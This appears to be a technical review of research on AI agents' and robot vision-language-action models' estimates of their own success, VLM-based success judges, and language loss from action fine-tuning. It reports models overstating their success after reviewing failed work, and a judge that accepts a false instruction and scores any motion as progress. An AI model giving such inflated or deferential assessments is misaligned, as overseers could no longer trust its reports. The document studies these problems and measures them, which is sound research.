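*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems in real software projects. A separate copy of the same model estimated the probability of success before the attempt, during it, and after seeing the finished code. The copy could read the project's files but couldn't run tests.

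| Model | Actual success | Mean forecast before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini succeeded 22% of the time but, after reviewing its finished work, put its chance of success at 77%. Its forecasts before the attempt were so close to 100% that they barely differed between tasks. The three models' forecasts before the attempt had Brier scores of 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Constant forecasts at each model's average success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

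Models may overestimate their success because they favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's code. GPT gave higher success estimates for its own code, but Gemini also gave higher estimates for GPT's, and both overestimated success whichever model had written the code. The bias therefore seems to apply to tasks of this kind in general and to depend little on whether the model wrote the code it is judging.

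For all three models, the forecast before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than the review of the finished code. In one case, the forecaster gave 45% because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible piece of code, the reviewer gave 82%, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a neat-looking solution draws attention away from what made the task hard. The evidence for this pattern is weak because none of the three differences is statistically significant, and 100 tasks leave large uncertainty (GPT's AUROC before the attempt could plausibly be from 0.50 to 0.75).

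Changes in the estimates during an attempt were no more useful for predicting whether it would succeed. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%, but the drops were similar in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the prompt only lowered every estimate. A correction fitted to GPT's original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, which a constant forecast of 35% would match. The prompt may have done more for Claude, since its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but this could also be due to chance.

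*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested a larger set of models on 1,140 short programming tasks. Here too, every model overestimated its success rate before trying, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models did not generally do better, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

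Barkan and colleagues then asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 longer tasks. The results only partly support the idea that estimates made before an attempt are better than estimates made after it. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the estimate after submission ranked the tasks significantly better than the estimate after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models' rankings improved during the early steps and then got worse, because their confidence rose quickly in attempts that would succeed and slowly caught up in those that would fail. Their average overconfidence grew as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became more doubtful in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. This may be because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues used an observer told to look for signs of confusion.

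Results for robot agents are also mixed. In the household tasks, confidence stated after the attempt separated right judgements from wrong ones better than confidence stated beforehand in five models and worse in three. The difference likely depends on how much of the outcome the reviewing model can see. Bread on the floor is visible in the last image if the model looks for it, but a transparent lid or a subtle bug leaves a final state that looks like success. Reviewing that state adds little evidence and tends to raise confidence in a failed attempt.

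Experience of failure helps somewhat. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, each of which the model had a 50% chance of being able to do. A success earned a dollar and a failure lost one. The models could see earlier jobs and their results. Even after failing about half the time, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%. But some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more jobs and earned much more. They hardly improved at ranking jobs by their likelihood of success, so they had become more cautious in general without learning much about which jobs to refuse.

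### Confidence about images

The models in these experiments are much larger than the backbone of a typical VLA. Small VLMs rarely control robots as agents, so the closest evidence for them comes from questions about images, where the model estimates the chance that its answer is correct rather than the chance that an action will succeed.

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs of several sizes to answer such questions and state their confidence. On difficult questions from many academic subjects, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which is about the size of OpenVLA, was right 38.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.50. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, its average stated confidence was close to 90%. The 72B version was right 53.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.39. OpenAI's o3, which can work with images while it reasons, was right 73.7% of the time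 and had an ECE of only 0.05.

Better accuracy explains only part of o3's lower ECE. On a test of visual mathematics, o3 was about as accurate as the earlier o1 (56% versus 51%), but its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.45 for o1. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to o3's training to reason with images. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two models to rule out other differences as the cause.

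They also presented the same problems as pictures and as text. The larger Qwen model had an ECE of 0.43 with pictures and 0.20 with text, and most other models also had a higher ECE with pictures. A robot gets most of its information about a scene from cameras, so tests on text questions probably overstate how well calibrated a VLM will be as a robot's backbone. The household agents may also have appeared better calibrated because they received written lists of objects.

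A model's confidence scores can be calibrated without depending much on the case at hand. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers changed parts of the written reasoning that came before a vision-language model's confidence score. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the distribution of scores for its visual perception barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. For a model with additional calibration training, the share was 70% to 79%. The training had apparently taught the model which scores suit which questions, without making the scores depend more on what it had just written. A robot model with the same problem could give a reasonable probability of success for picking up mugs in general, then give the same probability after writing that the mug had slipped.

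## Asking an unmodified vision-language model about a separate policy

Engineers can use two models to avoid the risk that action fine-tuning damages language ability. A VLA moves the robot, while a separate VLM, never trained to output actions, receives the camera images and answers questions about the robot's work. This arrangement works with any VLA, but the VLM has only the images and whatever text someone gives it, without access to the VLA's weights or activations.

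*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers. It compares the resources each verdict requires, how early and how often verdicts are available, and how informative a high score is about the task. Verdicts that are easier to get are generally less informative. People give the most direct verdicts but require the most resources. Signals from the policy itself require almost none, but they mostly show whether a situation is familiar to the policy. A separate vision-language model falls between the two.

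### Success as a yes/no question

The simplest approach is to show the VLM a video and ask whether the robot succeeded. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) called this SuccessVQA, after visual question answering. The model received an eight-frame clip and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?", and answered yes or no.

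Du and colleagues used Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM with 3 billion parameters. Without further training, it performed close to chance in a simulated household. On videos of people doing everyday tasks, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 50% with no worked examples and 52% with four. They therefore trained it as a separate judge, fine-tuning its vision layers on clips that people had labelled and keeping its language layers frozen.

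In the household, the fine-tuned model was 83.4% accurate on new episodes, averaging its accuracy on successes and on failures. Human raters would score only about 88%, because they sometimes disagree. The model was 85.0% accurate when agents absent from the training data performed familiar tasks, so judging an outcome apparently takes little knowledge of the agent. Its accuracy fell to 59.3% on new tasks.

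The general pretraining helped most when the camera changed. When video of a real robot inserting a gear came from a different camera, a detector built for that one task fell from 98.4% to 53.1%, while Flamingo fell only from 94.4% to 89.8%.

Some papers still use yes/no questions. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for example, a model has to determine from a video whether a robot loading a coffee machine has finished grasping the capsules. But a yes or no alone doesn't show how close the decision was.

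### Reading the probability of "True"

An earlier method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), got a graded score by giving a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and asking for a completion percentage for each. This worked reasonably well with Google's Gemini but badly with open models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models could interpret the videos but were poor at following the format and producing numbers. Their method never asks for a number:

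1. Take the video from its beginning up to some time t.
2. Add a sentence claiming that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, and ask whether the claim is true.
3. Read the probability that the next token is "True", without generating any text.
4. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of the same video.

The score at time t is the logarithm of that probability:

r(t) = ln p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

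Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.01 near the start, 0.1 in the middle and 0.6 at the end. The log-probability scores are then −4.6, −2.3 and −0.5. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores from 0 at the episode's lowest to 1 at its highest, which puts the middle point at 0.56. This rescaling requires the whole video, and even a failed attempt peaks at 1, so only the raw scores can help distinguish success from failure.

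Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the instruction's words, which worked less well. They suspect that if the instruction is to peel an apple, the model gives "apple" a high probability as soon as one appears in the video, whether or not the robot peels it.

The main test used 497 successful episodes covering 113 real-world tasks. It measured how well the scores put the frames in chronological order, with 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. TOPReward scored 0.94 and GVL 0.32 with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM. With Molmo2-8B, also open, TOPReward scored 0.62 and GVL about 0. These models evidently contained information about progress that was lost when they had to write it as a percentage.

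Any number that always rises over time would also get a perfect score on this test, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's score depended on the instruction. For 150 successful videos, the average raw score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. The score therefore depends on the task. But −1.68 corresponds to a probability of about 19%, which would be far too low as a stated chance of success, since all 150 attempts succeeded. The figure may be low partly because other tokens share the probability.

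The ranking was much better than the calibration. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the method separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.97 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Robometer, a model trained on robot data for this purpose, reached 0.93. However, these results use a more complex score than the probability of "True". The score adds how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" grew between the start and end of the video to how strongly it preferred "Yes" to "No" when asked about the full video. Chen and colleagues standardised both parts across all test attempts, so an operator with a single video would need statistics from earlier ones.

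The method is also sensitive to formatting. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the same prompt in the usual chat format, Qwen's ordering score fell from 0.945 to 0.500. Gemini's interface requires that format, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Judges that assume success

Most of TOPReward's progress tests used successful episodes. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined failures more closely and found that prompted VLMs tend to answer as if the robot had followed its instructions.

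In their example, Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a score at each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next. This score rewarded any movement, including movement towards the opposite goal. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models less likely to challenge what the user has said.

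Their remedy, Describe & Assess, hides the instruction from the model while it describes the video. The same VLM can do every step, but the description and the assessment share no context:

- The first prompt produces a list of objects from the video and the instruction, including irrelevant ones.
- The second asks for a description of each frame in terms of those objects. It leaves out the instruction and warns that the robot is imperfect and may do things that make no sense.
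- The third supplies the instruction and the description but no video. The model first writes what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each frame against that.

Memmel and colleagues tested the method on 27 successful and 27 failed attempts at 14 tasks chosen because they require close attention. They measured how well the final scores ranked better attempts above worse ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Describe & Assess scored 0.67 using Gemini 3 Flash, while the same model scored about 0.44 when asked directly. TOPReward scored 0.24, but it ran on the smaller Qwen model, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

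The direct question scored slightly higher than Describe & Assess at putting the frames in chronological order (0.96 against 0.91), but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones. A smoothly rising progress curve is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise failure.

On another benchmark, hiding the instruction and asking for a success criterion beat a direct question only when the list of objects was included. The direct question scored 0.49. Without the list, the other approach scored 0.46, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. Adding the list raised its score to 0.63.

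TOPReward's AUROC of 0.94 is compatible with its poor results here. Memmel and colleagues used the plain probability of "True", and some of the failed attempts in their tests look very much like successes. In one task, the robot has to press the enter key, and the only sign of success is a small change on a screen.

A biased judge does more damage when a robot learns from its scores. Memmel and colleagues trained a π0 policy to put fruit in a bowl, using each judge's scores as the reward. The policy initially succeeded 10% of the time because it kept picking up a toy ice cream cone. It reached 100% in about 90 minutes with scores from Describe & Assess, but ended at 5% with scores from TOPReward, which were also high for the ice cream cone. Wan and colleagues explain that training searches for whatever behaviour scores highly, so even one rare kind of error can make a usually accurate verifier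 useless as a reward.

Newer models may have less need for a separate description step. On a third benchmark, with scores from 1 to 5, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning had an average error of 0.63 without that step. Describe & Assess had the same error when running on the newer GPT-6 Astra.

Accurate judgements still take time. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked current models 80 questions about whether a robot had made progress and 80 about whether it had completed a step. GPT-6 Astra got 76% and 82.5% right but took almost nine seconds per question. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took about 0.3 seconds and got 55% and 65% right. A VLA can issue hundreds of commands in nine seconds, so the slower model may detect a problem too late to prevent a failure.

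An accuracy figure also applies only to the kind of video it was measured on. Wan and colleagues cite a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and artificially generated videos of the same tasks.

### Judging an attempt and forecasting one

SuccessVQA, TOPReward and Describe & Assess all judge what has already happened. Write D(t) = 1 if the task is complete at time t, and 0 otherwise. TOPReward's question concerns

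P(D(t) = 1 | video up to t, instruction),

while a forecast concerns q, the probability that this policy will succeed from its current state. Made-up numbers for two policies putting a mug on a shelf show the difference:

| Moment | Is the task complete? | q for a reliable policy | q for an unreliable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first movement | No | 95% | 20% |
| Gripper closed around the mug | No | 98% | 50% |
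| Mug on the floor, out of reach | No | 0% | 0% |
| Mug on the shelf, attempt over | Yes | 100% | 100% |

A perfect judge of completion would answer "no" in each of the first three rows for both policies. Its answer before the attempt would not be useful. Once the attempt is over, the two questions have the same answer.

A progress percentage also differs from a probability of success. In one of Memmel and colleagues' examples, a robot had to weigh out exactly 16 grams of coffee and stopped at 14.8. Describe & Assess correctly reported a failure and gave the final frame a progress score of 92%. That score is a sensible measure of progress, but it would be badly wrong as a probability of success.

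Some prompts are meant to correct for optimism. *SOLE-R1* (2026) prompted Gemini models to give the current progress as a percentage, warned them that the previous estimate might be wrong, and told them to be conservative if unsure. Such a warning may only lower every estimate, as the instruction to look for bugs did for GPT in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment.

An operator can ask a VLM to forecast a policy's success before the robot moves, but the starting image doesn't show which policy will control the robot. The original backbone had the same limitation and gave both checkpoints a 65% chance of success. Researchers have tried giving the VLM either a record of past attempts or a written description of the robot.

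### Past attempts in the prompt

*Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put the record of past attempts directly into the VLM's prompt. In its system, LITEN, GPT-5-mini broke a task into steps and a version of π0.5 carried them out. Neither model received further training between attempts.

After each attempt, GPT-5-mini compared the first and last images of every step to judge whether the robot had succeeded. If the robot had failed, GPT-5-mini also described what it did instead, why it failed, and what small change might help. These answers went into the prompt for the next plan. The prompt also included a note that the VLA's results vary from one try to the next, and an order of preference for choosing instructions: first those very likely to succeed in the current scene, then untried ones, then reworded versions of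 those that had tended to fail.

Shah and colleagues tested LITEN with a real robot arm on three tasks: stacking objects, emptying bowls and clearing objects off a table. They ran ten trials, each with up to five attempts. LITEN's success rate rose steadily over the attempts, while a planner without feedback almost never completed a task. In the bowl task, performance dropped sharply when the record listed only successes and failures and omitted what the robot had done instead and why.

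The planner learned things about this particular VLA from the record that it could not have learned from a photograph. For example, the VLA was instructed to put a green cube on a plate but picked up a can of green beans instead, because it tended to go for larger objects. In its next plan, the planner instructed the VLA to pick up the can.

This is evidence that a VLM can use a policy's history to choose instructions that are more likely to work. It doesn't show that the VLM could state how likely they are, because Shah and colleagues never asked for a probability. One of LITEN's common failures suggests that the VLM might not do this well. If a difficult step, such as stacking one can on another, happened to succeed early on, the planner kept choosing it even after it had failed several times. LITEN also tended to attribute failures to the wording of an instruction when the real cause was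 a lack of precision. For example, if the robot had missed the top of a block, the next plan might tell it to aim for the centre.

The history can also mislead because the VLM writes it. If the VLM mistakes a failure for a success, that mistake becomes evidence in the next prompt. When Shah and colleagues gave the model whole videos to reflect on, it sometimes described objects that weren't there or assumed that failed steps had succeeded, so LITEN used only the first and last images.

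### A written description of the robot

*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model a document about the robot's body and software. A program generates the document from the robot's configuration files and running software, listing the joints, sensors, gripper limits and available commands, and marking anything it can't establish as unknown.

The document also distinguishes completing a command from achieving its physical result. In the experiment, a report that the gripper had closed successfully meant only that the fingers had reached their target position. The robot had no sensor to detect whether it was holding anything, so the document listed this as unknown. A model with this information has less reason to treat a completed command as a successful grasp.

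Guarino and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that would make a simulated robot pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa, with and without a document that included the limits of the robot's gripper and arm. With the document, the model produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, the model used all 110 minutes it had and failed all 19 grasp attempts. It spent part of that time finding those limits by trial and error.

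The difference is large, but it comes from one run in each condition. The model was also writing the robot's program itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a description helps a VLM assess a separate VLA. A description of the body would not distinguish two VLAs running on the same robot unless it also included something like LITEN's record of what each policy had managed to do. The agent checked whether the robot could support a request before acting, but the experiment measured whether its programs worked, not whether it could predict their success rate.

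### Google DeepMind's two-model robots

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models use this division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) paired a VLA with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER for "embodied reasoning"), a VLM with additional training for tasks such as planning and estimating progress. The ER model handles conversation with the user, divides the job into steps and calls the VLA as a tool. The robot moves on to the next step when the ER model judges the current one complete.

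In a test on long tasks, the team compared ER 1.5 with the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash in the supervising role, using the same VLA:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning, and errors in success detection were the smallest category for both models. The same VLA also failed less often under ER 1.5. This may be chance, or ER 1.5 may have given it instructions that were easier to follow. The chance of success, q, depends on the instruction as well as the policy, so a supervising model can change the quantity it is supposed to predict.

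*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also tested success detection in real time. The team ran each model five times a second on recorded attempts and applied a late answer to the frame at which it arrived, not the frame that prompted it. Models that reasoned for a long time did badly because their answers were out of date.

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, according to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), and Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that follows continuous video while the robot works and can detect spills and slips during an attempt. Earlier versions judged success from still images. Of the models Hansen and Xu compared, the new one detected success most accurately.

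Their progress test requires the model to place a frame in one of five bands of task completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models. It did better at finding when a particular event occurs, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It is therefore safer for a robot to use ER 2 to decide when to switch steps than to report how far along it is.

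These tests concern events already shown in the video. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also mentions a benchmark for judging whether a task is possible at all, which is closer to a forecast. But whether a task is possible depends on the policy attempting it. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 can direct any VLA a developer connects to it, so to forecast success it would also need a record of what that VLA can do.

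## How action fine-tuning damages language output

Unlike a separate VLM, a fine-tuned VLA has the policy in its own weights. But action fine-tuning also changes the parts of the network that the VLA would need to put a forecast into words. In several experiments, researchers asked a backbone ordinary questions before and after action fine-tuning, and many of the later answers were unreadable.

### Where the training signal goes

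The language head gives each token k a score by multiplying the backbone's final activations, h, by a set of weights for that token, w_k. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

z_k = w_k · h, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In a VLA that outputs actions as tokens, the loss is −ln p_a, where a is the token for the demonstrated movement. Each training step raises the score of a in proportion to 1 − p_a and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. Suppose that, early in training, the model gives the word "The" a probability of 60% and the right action token almost none. The step then greatly lowers the score of "The" and raises that of the action token. Soon words have almost no probability after a robot's camera image, so further steps barely lower their scores. The rest of training mostly moves probability among action tokens.

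A question about success comes with the same sort of image as a command and passes through the same layers and output weights. Unless the training mix includes similar images paired with text answers, nothing trains the network to treat the question differently from a command. RT-2's web data provided some training of this kind, while OpenVLA's robot-only data provided none. This explanation follows from the loss function, but the experiments below don't separate the effect of the output layer from that of the layers beneath it, so they don't establish how much of the damage it explains.

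RT-2 can output only action tokens when it is prompted with a robot task. An engineer could do the reverse and block action tokens whenever someone asks a question. The model would then have to produce words, but from activations that fine-tuning had shaped for movement.

When a model has an action expert, fine-tuning may not train the language head at all. The loss compares the expert's output with the demonstrated movement, and its gradient flows back through the expert into the backbone, unless the developers block it there as they did in π0.7. The gradient never passes through the language head, so the head's weights can stay the same while the activations it receives from the backbone change.

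How the expert connects to the backbone probably affects the damage too. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs built on Qwen backbones. In QwenPI, the expert reads the backbone's activations at every layer, as in π0. In QwenGR00T, it reads only the final activations, which the language head also uses. Training on the action loss adjusts those activations to suit the expert, and no loss measures whether the head can still turn them into sensible words.

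### Unreadable answers

In *PriorVLA*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 a few questions about images, asking it to name objects, read digits, count things, describe a scene and say what the robot should do next. The released model answered coherently, but after full fine-tuning on robot tasks, its answers to the same questions were unreadable. Guo and colleagues present these examples as an illustration, not a benchmark.

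The released π0.5 had already had extensive action training and still gave good answers about pictures, so action training doesn't always destroy language. The damage came in a later, narrower stage, when Guo and colleagues adapted the model to particular tasks. Outside developers do much the same when they fine-tune a π model on their own recordings, although π0.7 and its fine-tuning recipe may behave differently. In a second version, the researchers froze the whole backbone except its vision encoder, and the answers stayed coherent.

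Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *LangForce* that language output could break down even without an image in the prompt. They gave a mathematical problem as plain text to their baseline, a QwenGR00T policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B. It began with a sensible phrase about differentiating the terms, then produced repetitive gibberish. The original VLM solved the problem. The most likely cause is that fine-tuning changed the activations that feed into the language head. Damaged vision can't explain the failure because the prompt had no image, and action tokens can't have displaced words because QwenGR00T doesn't train the language head on actions.

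Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data alone and tracked their scores on four standard sets of image questions. One set, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The paper doesn't name the robot data or give the wording of the POPE prompt.

A POPE score of 0.04% shows that the model stopped giving useful answers, but it doesn't show that the network stopped detecting objects. The score is too low to be a measure of poor vision, because half of the correct answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions are "yes", so a model that guessed would get about 50% right. If the score is accuracy, the model can have produced hardly any usable answers. Researchers also often report POPE as an F1 score, which counts only correct "yes" answers as hits, so a model that always answered "no" would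 score zero.

Yu and colleagues then mixed general image questions with the robot data in equal parts, but the scores still fell steeply as training went on. They conclude that mixing the data reduces the damage but does not solve the underlying problem.

### What changed inside the backbone

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, looked for the damage layer by layer. Their main model had a backbone of half a billion parameters and a separate action network that predicts continuous movements. They compared its activations for text tokens with those of the original VLM, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the original activations for n inputs into a matrix X and the fine-tuned ones into Y, and subtract each column's mean. Then

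CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the inputs lie in the same arrangement relative to one another in both models.

After ordinary fine-tuning, similarity fell with depth and reached 0.34 at layer 24. This is the last layer and feeds the language head, so the result fits the idea that text fails because the head receives unfamiliar activations. Over the same 10,000 training steps, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about objects, their attributes and their positions. Many GQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that could still write "yes" would probably have kept more than 6% of its accuracy even if it understood nothing.

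To prevent the drift, Dalal and colleagues ran a frozen copy of the original VLM alongside the one in training and penalised the difference between them:

L_anchor = average of (H_trained − H_frozen)²,

where H stands for the activations, and the average runs over every layer, every image and text token, and every feature. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's internal activations. With this penalty alone, the average similarity across layers was 0.95.

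They also trained the backbone to name the direction of the demonstrated movement with one of six words, such as "left" or "up". With both additions, the similarity was 0.91 and the model kept about 65% of its GQA accuracy. The table shows success averaged over three altered versions of simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO.

| Training | Robot success | GQA accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | 43.1% | 100% |
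| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 6% |
| Anchoring and direction words | 71.9% | about 65% |

So this backbone didn't have to lose most of its language ability to become a better policy. But accuracy fell by a third even though CKA similarity was still 0.91, so CKA is an imperfect measure of how much language ability a model retains. CKA ignores rotations, so if fine-tuning rotated all the final activations together, CKA would still be 1, but an unchanged language head could turn them into nonsense. The anchoring penalty does penalize rotations, which may partly explain why it preserves answers as well as similarity scores.

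### Lost connections or competing goals

Lian and colleagues cite *ChatVLA* (2025), an earlier attempt to combine conversation and robot control in one model. *ChatVLA* attributes the damage to language output to spurious forgetting, in which robot training overwrites the links between what the model sees and the words for it, and to task interference, in which control and understanding conflict because they use the same weights.

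If action fine-tuning mainly breaks links, the knowledge behind them may survive, and a modest amount of training on image questions should preserve or restore the links. If the goals of the two tasks conflict, this training helps less while both tasks share weights.

The failure of equal mixing in TwinBrainVLA looks more like interference. But the anchored model improved at control while keeping most of its visual question answering ability, so any conflict between the two is only partial. Mixing has also worked better elsewhere. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Magma, a VLA trained on robot and image-language data together, as having kept its ability to answer questions about images. The choice of questions, the learning rate and the length of training could all explain the difference, but none of these experiments varied them one at a time.

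A more direct test would be to take a VLA that had stopped answering questions, freeze most of it, and retrain a small part on a few hundred image questions. If the model quickly recovered on objects absent from those questions, that would suggest fine-tuning had broken the links between its knowledge and its language output. If it had to learn everything again, it had probably lost the knowledge.

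### Fluency, vision and instructions

Action fine-tuning can cause several kinds of language damage, which don't always occur together. The QwenGR00T baseline lost the ability to produce fluent text. *LangForce*, which adds a training term intended to keep instructions useful for choosing actions, preserved the ability to converse in text. Lian and colleagues warn that its conversations about images may still get worse, because the vision layers adapt to control.

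Another, simpler addition to the baseline trained it to predict the instruction from the image. This model wrote fluent sentences with the wrong content. It answered a question about LLMs with an order to pick up some broccoli and place it next to a blue brush, and it described a VLA as "a blue cloth". A reader would notice these mistakes at once, but if someone asked the model for a percentage, a similar mistake could produce a plausible answer such as "80%".

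A policy can also lose sensitivity to instructions, and this can go unnoticed while it keeps succeeding. Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA to put a green mug on a plate, then asked for the pink mug instead. The model picked up the green one in 90% of trials. With anchoring and direction words, it picked up the pink mug in every trial but got it onto the plate in only 40%.

Robot data can make instructions almost redundant. If every scene in the data has only one task, a policy can look at the scene and ignore the words. Lian and colleagues express this as a bound on how much instructions and actions can tell about each other once the image is known:

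I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the image. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With one task per scene, it is zero, so the instruction can't add anything.

To see how far this went in practice, they trained policies with no instructions at all:

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
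|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share the same objects and layout, so the 9.8% success rate is about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten at random. These results show that many tasks can be done without instructions, but they don't show that normally trained policies ignore instructions. The normally trained policy must have used its instructions in the Goal suite to reach 97.4%.

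To state its chance of success in words, the model has to write a readable number, recognise the relevant parts of the scene, and understand what would count as success. It needs only the last two abilities to give a meaningful answer-token probability.

Sensitivity to instructions is a more complicated requirement, because a forecast can be accurate even when the policy has lost that sensitivity. The policy that kept reaching for the green mug had almost no chance of success when told to fetch the pink one. To forecast that failure, a model would have to interpret the request correctly and have information that its own actions would not follow it. Without that information, it would predict success because the task appears easy.

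A policy that follows instructions can still be overconfident if it judges its chance of success by how well it understands the task. Fang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned π0 on 50 simulated tasks, many with unfamiliar objects or wording. On average, it moved its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. If the model had predicted success whenever it found the right object, it would have predicted success almost three times as often as it succeeded.

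### When "Yes" and "No" are the only options

Suppose a VLA writes gibberish when someone asks whether the robot will succeed. An experimenter can still ignore the text and compare the scores for two words:

c = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) = σ(z_Yes − z_No),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This always gives a number between 0 and 1. If "Yes" has a probability of one in ten million and "No" one in a hundred million, c is 91%. The model would almost never write either word, yet the result looks like a confident forecast.

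From the formula for the scores, the number depends on

z_Yes − z_No = (w_Yes − w_No) · h.

Training an action expert can change c by changing h, even if both sets of weights stay the same. If the difference in scores goes from 1 to −2, c falls from 73% to 12%, although the question, image and language head are unchanged. The drop could reflect a lower chance of success, but it could just as well be a side effect of learning to move the arm.

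The total probability of "Yes" and "No" is worth reporting because a tiny total is a warning sign that fine-tuning has damaged the model's language output. But the total alone doesn't show whether the answers are informative. The relative probabilities of the two words might still be meaningful when action tokens take nearly all the probability, and a model that always writes "Yes" has a large total even though its answers don't help the operator predict success.

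The essential test is to compare c with the policy's success rate over repeated attempts from the same start, including on tasks the experimenters didn't use to choose the prompt. With 50 successes and 50 failures, a meaningless score has an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of experiments, so 0.6 from an experiment that small would be weak evidence. Trying many prompts and keeping the best one would make it weaker still.

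Even a reliable link with success wouldn't prove that c answers the question. The final activations might differ between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and the gap between "Yes" and "No" could pick up that difference by accident. An operator could still use such a number, after fitting a correction to past outcomes. To call it a report, though, one would want to see it respond to the meaning of the words. A few changes to the question would test this:

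| Change | If c answers the question | If c is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the robot will fail | c becomes roughly 1 − c | c may hardly change |
| Ask about an object that isn't there | c falls close to 0 | c may hardly change |
| Compare "purple" with "seven" instead | The link with success disappears | The link may be just as strong |

The first change also helps measure any general preference for "Yes". Suppose c is 0.91 when the question is about success and 0.90 when it is about failure. Averaging the first number with one minus the second gives (0.91 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.505, so almost all of the apparent confidence came from that preference.

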